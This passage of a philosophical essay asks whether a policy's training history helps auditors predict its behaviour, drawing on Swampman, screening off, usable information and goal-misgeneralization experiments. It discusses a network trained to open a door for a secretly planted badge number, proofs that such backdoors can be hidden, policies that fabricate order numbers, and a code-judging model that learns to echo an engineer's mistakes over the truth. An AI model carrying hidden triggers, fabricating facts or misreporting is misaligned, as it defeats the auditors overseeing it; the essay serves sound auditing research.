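Richmond agrees with Millikan that nobody can show what representation is by insisting that Swampman has it. He thinks Swampman is useful for testing which features an explanation depends on. Researchers found out what makes a toad hunt by showing it cardboard worms that lacked some features of real prey and seeing whether it still responded. The fact that cardboard worms are not prey is no objection to these experiments. Similarly, a philosopher can imagine removing a creature's history and see whether the explanations of its behaviour still work.

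In Richmond's version, Davidson goes to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman to another, and neither laboratory knows which of them it has. Both laboratories test their subject's memory, scan its brain and model how it finds its way around. Richmond sees no way in which the models of Swampman would do worse, whether at predicting its behaviour, tracing its neural basis or guiding medical treatment. He concludes that explanations in terms of representations do not rely on a history of selection, and that scientists should not define representation by such a history.

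A person who loses part of the brain may perform a task as well as before because another part has taken over, so researchers would be wrong to conclude that the lost part was never involved. For the test to work, Richmond therefore has to rule out the possibility that the second laboratory makes up for the missing history in some other way, such as by collecting more behavioural data. The laboratory seems to have no reason to do this, since its staff don't know that anything is missing.

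If the test succeeds, it removes history only from explanations of how a single system, as it now is, does what it does. Other questions still need historical answers. Richmond himself says that a scientist who wants to know how a brain came to be organised as it is has to look at its evolution. Papineau's question of why so many separate species have similar representational systems also needs a historical answer.

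It does even less to show that history is useless as evidence. Richmond changes the subject's history and keeps what the laboratories know the same. Testing whether knowing the history helps would require keeping the subject the same and changing what the laboratory knows. Suppose both laboratories receive a file on Davidson's life, which records that he learned French from a teacher who had never heard a native speaker. Each now has a reason to test its subject's pronunciation early, and each is likely to find the same odd vowels. The file helps the laboratory that has Swampman as much as the other one, as long as Swampman matches the person it describes. Without the file, both might have found the vowels eventually, or run out of time and money first.

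Richmond remarks that the murky history of the brain is only weakly informative about its present structure. This claim about evidence may well be correct, but it concerns millions of years of unrecorded evolution. It doesn't follow that a record of one person's education, or of one training run, would be equally uninformative.

### As if optimized

The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski comes closer than most participants to treating the debate as a question about prediction. Demski is interested in a version of teleosemantics on which a thing means whatever it has been optimized to reflect. Swampman looks like a problem for this view, since nothing optimized it. In the blog post *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski answers that "optimized" can be understood as a hypothesis justified by how well it predicts. Someone who guesses that Swampman's eyes, hands and beliefs will serve their ordinary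 biological purposes well will be right about many of Swampman's features, whatever produced them.

James Diacoumis had objected that this abandons teleosemantics. It may be useful to describe Swampman's thoughts as if some process had optimized them to fit the world, but the original theory requires that a process actually did so. In reply, Demski distinguishes historical optimization, where an optimizing process really produced the thing, from structural optimization, where the thing has the sort of structure such a process would produce. He treats the choice between them as open and accepts that each has a drawback. The structural notion, for example, implies that the characters "1+1=2" would mean something even if drifting gas happened to form them.

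Diacoumis seems right that the structural notion gives up what was distinctive about teleosemantics. But his objection is about what makes a thought meaningful, and it does not undermine the predictions. Since Swampman's vision works as though selection had shaped it, we can predict that Swampman will step around the tree, and we will be right on either notion.

The forecaster can often predict better by treating a policy as if it had a specific training history than by treating it as if it had been optimized for a goal. Suppose she has an untrained duplicate of the coin-and-wall policy. If she treated it as if it had been optimized to reach coins, she would be wrong as soon as somebody moved the coin. She would predict better by treating it as if it had been trained with the coin always at the wall. A real training history includes accidents and omissions, which are often what an auditor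 most needs to know about.

### Forecasts that a duplicate inherits

Both of Millikan's connections can apply to policies. Suppose a company has trained twenty policies to handle refunds, using the same data and rewards but a different random seed each time. When a customer gives no order number, eighteen of the twenty make one up. The company then trains another policy, T, in the same way. Like the student reasoning about frogs, an auditor who has not tested T can use this shared history to estimate a probability of roughly 0.9 that T will make up order numbers too.

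Suppose coin tosses have produced D, an untrained duplicate of T, and the auditor knows that the weights match. She can reuse the salivation argument. Policies trained as T was generally make up order numbers, so T probably does. D has the same weights, so if T does, D does too. She should therefore expect D to make up order numbers with the same probability, roughly 0.9, even though D is not one of the policies the company trained and the refund data had no effect on it.

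The inheritance is exact. Let H be what the auditor knows about T's training, M the fact that D and T have the same architecture and weights, and K everything else she knows. Let B_T and B_D be the same behaviour, on the same inputs, by T and by D. Then

P(B_D | H, M, K) = P(B_T | H, M, K) = P(B_T | H, K)

The first two probabilities are equal because the same weights compute the same outputs. The last two are equal because fair coin flips were equally likely to produce any setting of the weights, so learning that they matched T's weights is no evidence about what those weights are. H therefore supports any forecast about D as strongly as it supports the same forecast about T.

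H is not part of D's history, so neither an etiologist nor a dispositionalist can say that the refund data helps to constitute a goal of D's. Yet H predicts D's behaviour as well as it predicts the behaviour of an ordinary policy with that history. The reason cannot be that H helps to constitute D's goal, though someone could suspect that with an ordinary trained policy.

The two connections support different predictions. The other twenty policies help predict habits that this sort of training usually produces, but not anything that depends on the seed, just as other humans don't help predict Davidson's piano playing. T helps predict everything the weights determine, including faults that none of the twenty share. For example, if T gives refunds twice to customers called Oliver, so does D. D's behavior is also evidence about T's training. If D recites a long passage from an obscure novel,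 the auditor has good reason to think that the novel was in T's training data, even though D itself was never trained on any text.

### A match too good to be chance

One objection is that nobody will ever encounter a policy whose weights were set by coin tosses and happen to match a trained policy's. With a billion 16-bit weights, such a match is so improbable that an auditor who found two identical files should conclude that somebody copied one from the other.

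She should, after comparing only a few weights. Suppose she initially trusted the story about coin tosses so firmly that she put the odds against copying at a trillion to one. The first three weights contain 48 bits, which fair coins would reproduce about once in 280 trillion attempts and copying would reproduce every time. If those three weights matched, the odds would be about 280 to one in favour of copying before she compared the other 999,999,997 weights.

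Millikan reports that biologists laugh at the Swampman story because large molecules such as haemoglobin do not form when their parts merely collide, but only through long sequences of reactions in the right order and with the right catalysts. A network has no equivalent obstacle. Any string of bits of the right length is a possible setting of the weights, so a duplicate of a trained network could arise without training, though this is extremely improbable.

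The forecast about D does not depend on how D got its weights, as long as they match T's exactly. A defender of the etiological view could object that the forecast may seem reasonable only because people can't help suspecting that D is a copy of T, in which case D would owe its weights indirectly to T's training. But an auditor who was certain that the coins had produced D's weights would still know that D computes whatever T computes. That auditor would make the same forecast as one who was certain of copying or one who had no idea.

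If the two files do not match exactly, knowing how the second was produced might help the auditor predict what it will do. Suppose the files differ in a thousand weights out of the billion, and the auditor cannot work out what effect those weights have. If coin tosses had produced the second file, the thousand values would be random, and the auditor would have no particular reason to expect them to serve anyone's purposes. If somebody copied the first file and then changed a thousand weights, that person probably had a reason, and the auditor should consider whether it was to plant a backdoor.

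## Whether knowing the weights makes history redundant

The auditor who found a thousand changed weights wanted to know who had changed them and why. A sceptic could reply that she doesn't need to know, because she has the weights, and their effect on the policy's behaviour is the same no matter who changed them. On this view, she should learn how the policy behaves by studying the policy itself. This is the most serious argument against using training history as evidence, and it is compatible with any view of Swampman.

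### Screening off

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described a theatre company whose leading man and leading lady sometimes fall ill. They usually eat at the same restaurant, where the food is occasionally bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives a 10 per cent chance of bad food on any night, and an 80 per cent chance that each actor falls ill after bad food, compared with 10 per cent otherwise. Each actor's overall chance of illness is therefore 17 per cent. If the stage manager hears that the leading lady is ill, the chance that the leading man is ill too rises to 43 per cent, because bad food is now much more likely.

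But suppose the restaurant has called to say that the food was bad. The leading man then has an 80 per cent chance of being ill, and learning whether the leading lady is ill doesn't change that. In Reichenbach's terminology, the state of the food screens off one actor's illness from the other's. In general, A screens off B from C when learning B doesn't change the probability of C for someone who already knows A.

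The food is a common cause of the two illnesses, whereas weights are a link in a chain: training produces the weights, and the weights produce the behaviour. Screening off works along chains as well, and Reichenbach used it to define what it is for one event to lie causally between two others. Let W be the complete weights and architecture, H a fact about the training history and B some behaviour. The sceptic claims that

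P(B | W, H) = P(B | W)

In the refund example, learning about the training data raised the auditor's forecast of a wrong refund from 0.325 to 0.49. The sceptic can accept that calculation but say that the training data helped only because she had not looked at the weights.

The argument succeeds only if the weights, the input and the random choice of words together determine the output. The auditor must also have the weights, which rules out anyone who can only send prompts to a company's server. Finally, having the weights must mean knowing what they imply.

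### What else affects the output

Weights, input and sampling noise do not, strictly, determine what a deployed model does. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. In the usual format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and that changing the batch size can change how it carries out the additions. The same request may therefore get slightly different word probabilities depending on how many other requests are processed with it. This can happen even without sampling noise, when the program always picks the most probable word.

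*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect across several chip types and batch sizes. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly varied, but those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied enough to affect the text the models generated.

The sceptic can repair the argument by adding the chip and the batch to the list of things that determine the output. Neither is part of the training history, and knowing what a model was trained on doesn't help predict which requests will be batched together.

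A training history can also be connected to behaviour by a route that doesn't go through the weights. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if two events have two separate common causes, knowing about one cause does not screen the events off from each other. Two actors who ate the same meal might also share a draughty hotel, so even if we know the food was fine, learning that the leading lady is ill would still make it more likely that the leading man is ill.

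Similarly, perhaps every refund request in the training data had an order number because the company's website doesn't accept requests without one. The history would then be evidence about which requests the policy will receive next month. A forecast of next month's wrong refunds depends on those requests as well as on the policy's reply to each, and the weights determine only the replies. The sceptic's equation therefore holds only if B is behaviour on a specified input, though that still covers much of what an auditor wants to know.

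### What the weights imply and what anyone knows

Someone who has no time to try any divisions might reasonably put the probability that 8,051 is prime at about a quarter, since 11 of the 40 numbers between 8,000 and 8,100 that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 are prime. If a friend then mentions that she got the number by multiplying 83 by 97, the probability drops to zero, although the number had those factors all along. Learning where the number came from was an easy way to learn something the number already implied.

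Probability theory in its usual form assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, and philosophers who apply it to reasoning usually treat truths of arithmetic the same way. A person who obeys the theory is therefore certain of everything that follows from what she knows, which philosophers call logical omniscience. An auditor with this ability would know a policy's output probabilities on every possible input as soon as she had the weights, because those probabilities follow from the weights by arithmetic. The equation P(B | W, H) = P(B | W) would hold for her, but no real auditor is logically omniscient.

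The statistician I. J. Good thought that probabilities could change through calculation alone, and called such probabilities dynamic. A chess player's estimate of her chances changes as she works through her opponent's possible replies, even though the position already determines the result of perfect play. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed weakening the rule about logical truths, so that a person must be certain of one only if she knows it is one. Under Hacking's rule, she can reasonably give 8,051 a one-in-four probability of being prime until she finds its factors or is told them. Other philosophers keep logical omniscience as an ideal of perfect rationality. An auditor can accept that ideal and still need a way to make forecasts when she falls short of it.

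The sceptic's reasoning also works in reverse, which is a sign that something is wrong with the conclusion drawn from it. Suppose the auditor has a complete training history: every text in the order in which the trainers used it, the code, the random seed and the type of chip. If every step of the run is repeatable, the same history will produce the same weights, so the history implies the weights, and

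P(B | W, H) = P(B | H)

This auditor would learn something from being given the weights, although the sceptic's reasoning implies that she would not. Without them, she would have to repeat the whole training run before she could try a single input. A record of the training history may similarly save her some of the work of finding out what the weights imply.

The training history can take fewer bits to describe than the weights. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much information a trained network contains by counting the bits needed to encode its training process. Counting the bits needed to store the weights can greatly overstate that information, particularly for a large model trained on little data.

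### Information that an auditor can use

Claude Shannon's standard theory of information doesn't account for how hard it is to work something out. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepting an opponent's encrypted messages. By Shannon's measure, the messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are nearly useless to anyone else.

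The alternative that Xu and colleagues propose starts with a set V of prediction rules that the predictor is able to use. Each rule f takes some side information X, or none, and returns a probability for every possible outcome. Someone with a laptop and one afternoon has a smaller V than someone with a data centre and a year. V must also allow the predictor to ignore the side information if she wants to. Her remaining uncertainty about an outcome Y, once she has X, is

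U_V(Y | X) = the smallest average of −log₂ f[X](Y) that any rule f in V achieves

The average is over the cases she might face. As with the training loss, the penalty for a case is low if the rule gave a high probability to what actually happened. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits. The information about Y that she can use from X, which Xu and colleagues call predictive V-information, is the amount by which X reduces her uncertainty:

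I_V(X → Y) = U_V(Y) − U_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible rule, this measure equals Shannon's. If V is smaller, the two can differ. In Shannon's theory, no calculation on X can increase the information it carries about Y, but with a limited V a calculation can, as when decrypting a message gives the reader information she could not use before.

The question about training history is what it adds for someone who already has the weights. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of the measure, for information that is usable beyond what another variable already provides. Applied to an auditor, it gives

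I_V(H → B | W) = U_V(B | W) − U_V(B | W, H)

If the sceptic's equation is true, the Shannon version of this quantity is zero, but the quantity itself can still be positive. It is zero for an auditor without limits, who gets everything from W, and for an auditor who can make nothing of the history, perhaps because it comes as a terabyte of logs in a format she can't open. History is useful to auditors between these extremes, who can draw some conclusions from it that they could not have drawn from the weights in the time they had.

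Finzi and colleagues develop a similar idea with an explicit limit on computing time. One of their examples is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string. If the seed has 256 bits and the string has a million, Shannon's theory puts the uncertainty about the string at 256 bits, since the seed determines the rest. Finzi and colleagues prove that the uncertainty is close to the full length of the string for a predictor that has the program but not the seed, and whose running time may grow only moderately with the string's length. A predictor that also has the seed can reproduce every bit. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

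They also ran an experiment with Rule 30, a simple recipe for updating a row of black and white cells. They trained one network to predict the row after eight updates from the starting row, and another to do the reverse. The forward network's predictions became as good as possible, but the backward network's stayed worse than those a predictor with unlimited computation could make. In a related experiment, they hid some of the starting cells from a network that had to predict the row after four updates. The computation it needed to reach the best possible predictions grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the network were trying every way of filling them in. Ten hidden cells can be filled in 1,024 ways, so giving the predictor their values would save it a lot of computation.

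*Computational relative entropy* (2025) reports the same kind of gap in quantum information theory, where an observer with limited computation may be unable to compress a state that has almost no entropy for an observer with unlimited computation.

These theories show that a history can be useful to an auditor who has the weights, but not that any particular history is. V-information is also an average over many cases, whereas an auditor usually has one policy and one record of how it came about. Finzi and colleagues partly address this by allowing the predictor's side information to be a single fixed string, such as one particular model.

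### Twelve bits and sixty-four bits

Suppose a company has trained a small network to control its office door. The network reads the number on a badge and either opens the door or leaves it shut. Badge numbers have 12 bits, so there are 4,096 possible numbers. An auditor who tests a thousand numbers a second can try them all in about four seconds and compare the results with the staff list.

Later she finds a message from a former engineer saying he trained the network to open the door for badge 2,731, which belongs to nobody. She learns nothing new about the door from this, because she has already tried 2,731. If the door stayed shut, the engineer may have been lying, or a colleague may have trained the behaviour away after he left, but her forecast is the same either way.

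Now suppose that badge numbers have 64 bits. Trying all of the roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible numbers would take 585 years at a billion a second. If the auditor tries a billion at random, she covers about 5 in every 100 billion. Say she starts with a 1 per cent probability that there is a planted number, one outside the staff list that somebody trained the network to accept. If there is one, her billion tests will almost certainly miss it, so finding nothing should lower her probability by less than a trillionth.

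The engineer's message is much stronger evidence than the billion tests, even if it doesn't mention the number. Suppose she thinks such a message would turn up for half of the networks that have a planted number and for one in a thousand of those that don't, since engineers occasionally make jokes. The message is then 500 times as likely if there is a planted number, so the odds that there is one rise from 1:99 to 500:99, a probability of 83 per cent. If the message also gives the number, she can test it and find out. She can then rely on the test result for that number and no longer needs the message, unless it mentions others.

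The conditional measure gives the same result. Suppose the auditor knows that there is exactly one planted number but can't use the weights to do better than guessing it. Her uncertainty about the number is 64 bits, and a trustworthy message that contains it reduces that to zero, so the message gives her 64 bits of usable information. By Shannon's measure, the message adds nothing to the weights, because they already determine which badges open the door. With 12-bit badges, it adds nothing by either measure, because she can try every number.

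A fair objection is that an auditor with the weights can read them as well as try inputs. If the network stores the planted number in some obvious way, an hour spent tracing its calculations may reveal it, and the engineer's message would again be redundant. The example therefore depends on his having hidden the number well. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that this is possible for some kinds of network. For other networks, the history should add less as methods for working out what a network does from its weights improve.

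The random tests are still good evidence that the door will almost never open for a badge number chosen at random. If visitors chose their numbers that way, the company would have nothing to worry about. But the former engineer would choose his deliberately, and his message is evidence about both what the network does with one input and who might present that input.

### Same weights, same function, same scores

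The sceptic's argument is about one policy and its weights. An auditor may also want to apply it when comparing two policies. If a new policy is the same as one she already understands, she may not need to ask how the new one was trained, but that depends on what she means by "the same".

If the weights and architecture are the same, she is right. She is also right if the weights differ but the two policies compute the same function, giving the same output probabilities on every input. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) contains a pair of networks small enough to check by hand. They use an operation called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

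Network 1: ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x)

Network 2: 1.5 × ReLU(x) + 0.75 × ReLU(2x)

Both networks output 3x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The paper proves that no reordering or rescaling of the parts would turn one network into the other. Even so, an auditor who understood Network 1 could predict every output of Network 2 without knowing anything about its origin.

She could not forecast how further training would change them. Suppose a trainer gives both networks the input 1, wants the output to be 2 instead of 3, and takes one step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.1. Network 1 now outputs about 2.33 for that input and Network 2 about 2.25. If their weights were identical, the step would have had the same effect on both. Companies fine-tune models repeatedly, so knowing that two policies agree on every input today may not be enough to forecast how they will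 behave next year.

How a network was produced may help predict how it will respond to more training. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares networks that each produce a single image. Some came from an open-ended evolutionary search, and others learned to produce the same image by gradient descent. The latter were much more disorganised inside. The paper suggests that this could affect how well networks generalise and continue to learn, though a network that draws one picture is very different from a language model.

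Whether two systems have the same function also depends on what the auditor counts as the output. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes two systems of four units each, one with feedback loops and the other a simple chain. Their input-output probabilities are identical if an observer reads one chosen unit in each, two steps after the input. The proof doesn't cover the other units. Likewise, two language models could give identical answers after writing different working notes, and an auditor who also cares about the notes should not treat the models as the same.

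Having the same test score is a much weaker kind of sameness. A score summarises a policy's outputs on a set of inputs, and even if something screens off two events from each other, a summary of it may not. A stage manager who knows only that the restaurant had "some trouble in the kitchen" can still learn something from the leading lady's illness. Similarly, an auditor who knows only that two policies score 98 per cent can still learn from their histories how they are likely to differ.

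In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) tested whether earlier training leaves differences between networks with nearly equal scores. Mutlu trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. Both networks in a pair started with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, making ten passes through each set, and the other learned the two sets in the opposite order.

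A network trained on new digits tends to become less accurate on the old ones, so at this point the two networks would have differed mainly in which digits they had been trained on last. To remove that difference, Mutlu then trained both on the same 50,000 images of all ten digits, in the same order, for up to 10,000 weight updates. A pair counted as matched once both networks were at least 97 per cent accurate and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other.

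Sixteen of the 20 pairs met this standard. On average, the matched networks still gave different answers for 3.06 per cent of images, which would be about 300 of the 10,000 images in MNIST's test set. Two networks can be equally accurate and still disagree because they make different mistakes. If each misclassifies 1.5 per cent of images and they share no errors, they will disagree on 3 per cent. The matched networks' internal activity differed too. Mutlu compared the networks in each pair at two layers, and the matched pairs averaged 0.139 on a scale where 0 means perfect agreement at both layers.

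When Mutlu extended the shared training to 50,000 updates for five pairs of networks, the paired networks still disagreed on 2.93 per cent of images. Disagreement also occurred when networks did not start with different digits. In another five pairs, every network saw all ten digits throughout, and only the order of upright and rotated images varied. The paired networks matched in accuracy but disagreed on 3.17 per cent of images.

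The networks in each pair differed only in the order of their early training, so that order very probably caused their disagreements. But an auditor who knew the order might not have been able to predict them. Training can amplify small differences, and swapping two batches of images might have produced just as much disagreement. Mutlu ran no control comparing the effect of reversing the tasks with that of such a trivial change, or with the variation between random seeds. Mutlu also didn't test whether knowing the order helps anyone predict which images a network will get wrong.

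The study also has only one author and uses small networks and one easy set of images, and Mutlu claims only that the effect exists in that setting. Still, it shows that two policies with nearly equal scores can differ on individual inputs because of earlier differences in their training, even after a long period of identical training. An auditor who has both networks can run them on any image she has, so knowing the order of training adds nothing for those images. But she can't run them on handwriting that nobody has collected yet, so she has to infer those answers from something else.

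## Forecasting goals from the training distribution

An auditor who cannot run a policy on next year's inputs may still know which inputs it was trained on and what earned reward. That knowledge can reveal a lot, as the policy that ran past a coin to the wall shows. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained it in 2022 on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a new obstacle course in each level. In their version, the coin was at the far end of every training level.

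People had guessed in advance that policies might fail this way in similar games. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) traces two of Langosco's other experiments to blog posts from 2019. Evan Hubinger had suggested a maze whose target stays in one place during training, and Matthew Barnett had suggested one in which keys are scarce in training and plentiful afterwards. With no trained policies to examine, each reasoned from the training levels to a mistake that a policy might make, and three years later Langosco's policies made both mistakes. This is only modest evidence for forecasting from history, because researchers publish striking failures more readily than uneventful successes, and nobody has counted the suggested failures that never appeared.

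### Goals that fit the training

A goal is training-compatible if every policy that pursued it perfectly would earn the highest possible reward on every training input. In Langosco's version of CoinRun, reaching the coin and reaching the far wall are both training-compatible. Standing still and running back to the start are not, because they earn nothing. The training levels and rewards rule out nearly everything a character could do in the game, which is why a forecaster can draw up a short list of candidate goals.

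Infinitely many goals are consistent with the training levels. If every training level had fewer than a thousand obstacles, one such goal is to reach the coin in levels with fewer than a thousand obstacles and avoid it in all others. A sensible forecaster ignores this goal because she thinks gradient descent is very unlikely to produce it. She therefore relies on a belief about how training works as well as on the list of training levels.

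Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define a related condition, which they call goal-environment ambiguity. Let U be the goal that the trainer rewards, Ũ some other goal, and S the set of input distributions available in training. The training environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ if, for every distribution in S,

the policies that are optimal for U = the policies that are optimal for Ũ

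An auditor can use a looser condition, that every policy optimal for the other goal is also optimal for the rewarded one. Suppose a trainer rewards a delivery robot for leaving parcels on the right doorstep, and the robot's goal is to leave them there and ring the bell. Some policies that earn full reward never ring, so the two goals have different optimal policies and the environment isn't ambiguous between them. But a policy that always rang would earn full reward too, and nothing in training would discourage it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore use the looser condition, as does the definition of "training-compatible" above.

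Friedl and colleagues prove that ambiguity creates a risk of goal misgeneralization. They assume that a training procedure could produce any policy that is optimal on the training distributions. If the environment is ambiguous between the rewarded goal and one that calls for very different behaviour elsewhere, the procedure may produce a policy that competently pursues the wrong goal on new inputs. This follows almost directly from the assumption, which gives policies with the intended goal no advantage over other optimal policies. In actual training, gradient descent reaches some optimal policies much more easily than others, so an auditor who wants to estimate the probability of misgeneralization has to find out which ones.

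In the same paper, Friedl and colleagues prove a less obvious result about mistakes in the training data. Suppose developers train a model to say whether pieces of code are correct, and reward it when an engineer agrees with its answer. The model could learn to give the true answer or to give the answer the engineer would give. If the engineer made no mistakes in training, both goals are training-compatible, and they differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice. But if the engineer made mistakes in a pattern the model could learn, always giving the true answer would lose reward, and under the paper's assumptions every fully capable model would give the engineer's answer. An auditor who learns that the labels contain patterned errors can therefore rule out honesty, but could not rule out either goal if the labels were flawless.

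The word "fully" matters. A real model that falls slightly short of the highest reward might tell the truth despite a few systematic errors, because those errors reduce its reward so little.

### How many counterexamples it takes

A single training level with the coin halfway along would make the wall goal incompatible with training, since a policy that always ran to the wall might miss that coin. But one such level would probably not stop training from producing that policy.

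Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level distinguishing if pursuing the wrong goal can cost reward there. Let α be the proportion of training levels that are distinguishing, and scale the rewards so that the total for a level lies between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so

average reward ≥ best possible average − α

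If training ends once a policy is within ε of the best possible average, and α is no larger than ε, the distinguishing levels do not rule out the wrong goal. For example, suppose 1 per cent of the levels are distinguishing and the trainers stop at a policy that earns 98 per cent of the maximum. That policy could have failed every distinguishing level and lost the rest of the 2 per cent through a few mistakes elsewhere.

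To find out how large α has to be in practice, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained policies to steer a mouse through mazes of 13 by 13 squares. They designed three games:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse earns reward for reaching cheese, which lies in the top left corner in ordinary levels and anywhere in distinguishing ones.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese lies on a dish in ordinary levels and usually apart from it in distinguishing ones.
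- In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns reward for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Ordinary levels have three keys and ten chests, and distinguishing levels have ten keys and three chests, so a mouse that collects every key wastes time.

They varied α, the share of training levels that were distinguishing, from 0.001 to 10 per cent, and also tried 0 and 100 per cent. They then tested each policy on distinguishing levels. With standard training, which picks levels at random, policies for Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests misgeneralized until α reached about 10 per cent. For Cheese on a Dish, 1 per cent was enough to prevent misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2 per cent was enough in CoinRun, but had not tried smaller proportions.

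The failing policies could still navigate mazes. They did well on ordinary levels, and on the distinguishing levels they reached the corner or the dish, or picked up more keys than they could use.

These proportions represent many levels. The paper's listed settings imply that a policy for Cheese in the Corner trained on roughly 1.6 million mazes. At 1 per cent, about 16,000 of those mazes had the cheese away from the corner, and the policy still tended to go to the corner. An auditor who read in a training record that the data included thousands of counterexamples could easily be more reassured than she should be.

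Even with the percentage, she could make only a rough forecast, because the threshold differed by about a factor of ten between similar-looking games. She also might not have guessed which game needed the fewest counterexamples, because in that game the researchers had tried to encourage policies to follow the dish by marking its position in six identical layers of the input and the cheese's in only one.

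She would also need to know how the trainers chose levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that search for levels with high regret, meaning levels where a policy earns much less reward than the best possible policy would. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so these methods repeat such levels far more often than random selection would. In Cheese in the Corner, all of the methods prevented misgeneralization when 1 per cent of the underlying levels were distinguishing. The most powerful method also edits levels to make similar ones and calculates the highest possible reward exactly. It was robust in all three games, even when one underlying level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

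The same editing method can do worse than random selection when the highest possible reward has to be estimated from past attempts, as happened in Keys and Chests. A mouse seldom does well by luck when chests are scarce, so those estimates were too low, and the method missed the levels that the policy most needed to train on.

Two policies could therefore pursue different goals even if their training records described the same source of levels, with the same 1 per cent of counterexamples. A record of which levels each policy actually trained on would be more useful. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum earns within ε of the best possible average on any mixture of the levels considered, as long as the policy can observe which level it is in. An auditor who knew that training had achieved this could forecast good behaviour without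 listing any wrong goals. But in their experiments, current methods sometimes missed this target, so it is not enough to know that the trainers aimed at it.

### Agents that learned to reach one object or two

A forecaster who knows which goals fit the training knows what to worry about, but not which goal the policy will have. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) try to predict that goal from a description of the training alone.

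Their agents are policies that move through 8-by-8 mazes, which they observe as images. Each training maze contains a goal object that is red, blue or black and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. Reaching the object gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, while every other step gives a reward of −0.1. An attempt lasts at most 200 steps. The walls change between mazes, but the goal object stays the same throughout a stage of 3 million steps.

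Brown and Young trained 12 agents in a single stage, one for each combination of colour and shape. They then trained eight copies of each agent in a second stage in the same kind of maze, giving each copy a different one of the eight red and black objects as its goal. Blue goals would have been redundant because the network receives red and blue in the same way, through one colour channel each. The second stage produced 96 more agents, eight of which had the same goal in both stages. Another 190 agents had training that included a distractor, an object that was visible but earned no reward, bringing the total to 298.

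An agent trained with a red cross as its only goal could go to the nearest object, to anything red or to anything cross-shaped, and each behaviour would fit its training. To find out what the agents had learned, Brown and Young put them in mazes with two objects. They used 24 objects, including green ones and two shapes that had never been goals, and tested each agent on all 276 pairs. For every pair they ran 100 attempts and recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

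The agents might have behaved erratically, since nothing in their training determined how they should choose between two unfamiliar objects. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much as chess federations rate players. The difference between two scores determines how likely the agent is to choose one object over the other:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

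The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict its choices in the rest. Among pairs where the agent had a clear favourite, the scores identified it 89.73 per cent of the time. The scores came from watching the same agent make other choices, so this figure does not measure how accurately training history forecasts them. It does show that an agent's choices are consistent enough for 24 numbers to summarise them fairly well, so a forecast from history would have something stable to predict.

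The agents' preferences depended on their training. Agents generally cared more about shape than colour, and they cared most about crosses and least about black, which was also the colour of the walls. They kept earlier preferences through later training. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, agents came to prefer that feature more strongly, and their preference for the new feature grew less than usual. For example, training on a red cross produced a much weaker preference for crosses in an agent that had already learned to reach another red object than in an agent that started with the red cross.

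### Simulating training with ten numbers

Brown and Young predict these preferences with a method called latent policy gradients. The method replaces the 4.8 million weights in each agent's network with a list w of ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes in the tests, and simulates how training would change that list.

Let φ be a list of ten ones and zeros that records an object's colour and shape. The value of the object to the agent is

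V(φ) = φ · S w

where S, the saliency matrix, is a ten-by-ten grid of numbers that says how readily training changes the value of each feature. It also allows training on one feature to affect another. If an agent faces objects A and B, the predicted probability that it reaches A first is

e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B) + 1)

The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither object, an outcome with a fixed value of zero.

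For each stage of training, the method takes 100 small steps that change w so as to make the simulated agent more likely to reach the goal object. It also adds a bonus for leaving the outcome uncertain, and a number τ sets the size of that bonus. The bonus is needed because otherwise the goal's value would keep rising for as long as the simulation ran. If v is the goal's current value and σ(v) = 1 / (1 + e^−v), the direction and size of each step are given by

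(1 − τv) × σ(v) × (1 − σ(v)) × Sᵀφ

(Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns exchanged.) The steps shrink to nothing when v reaches 1/τ, and until then they all point in the same direction, Sᵀφ. Brown and Young can therefore calculate where the process would end without going through the steps:

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ · S w_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ

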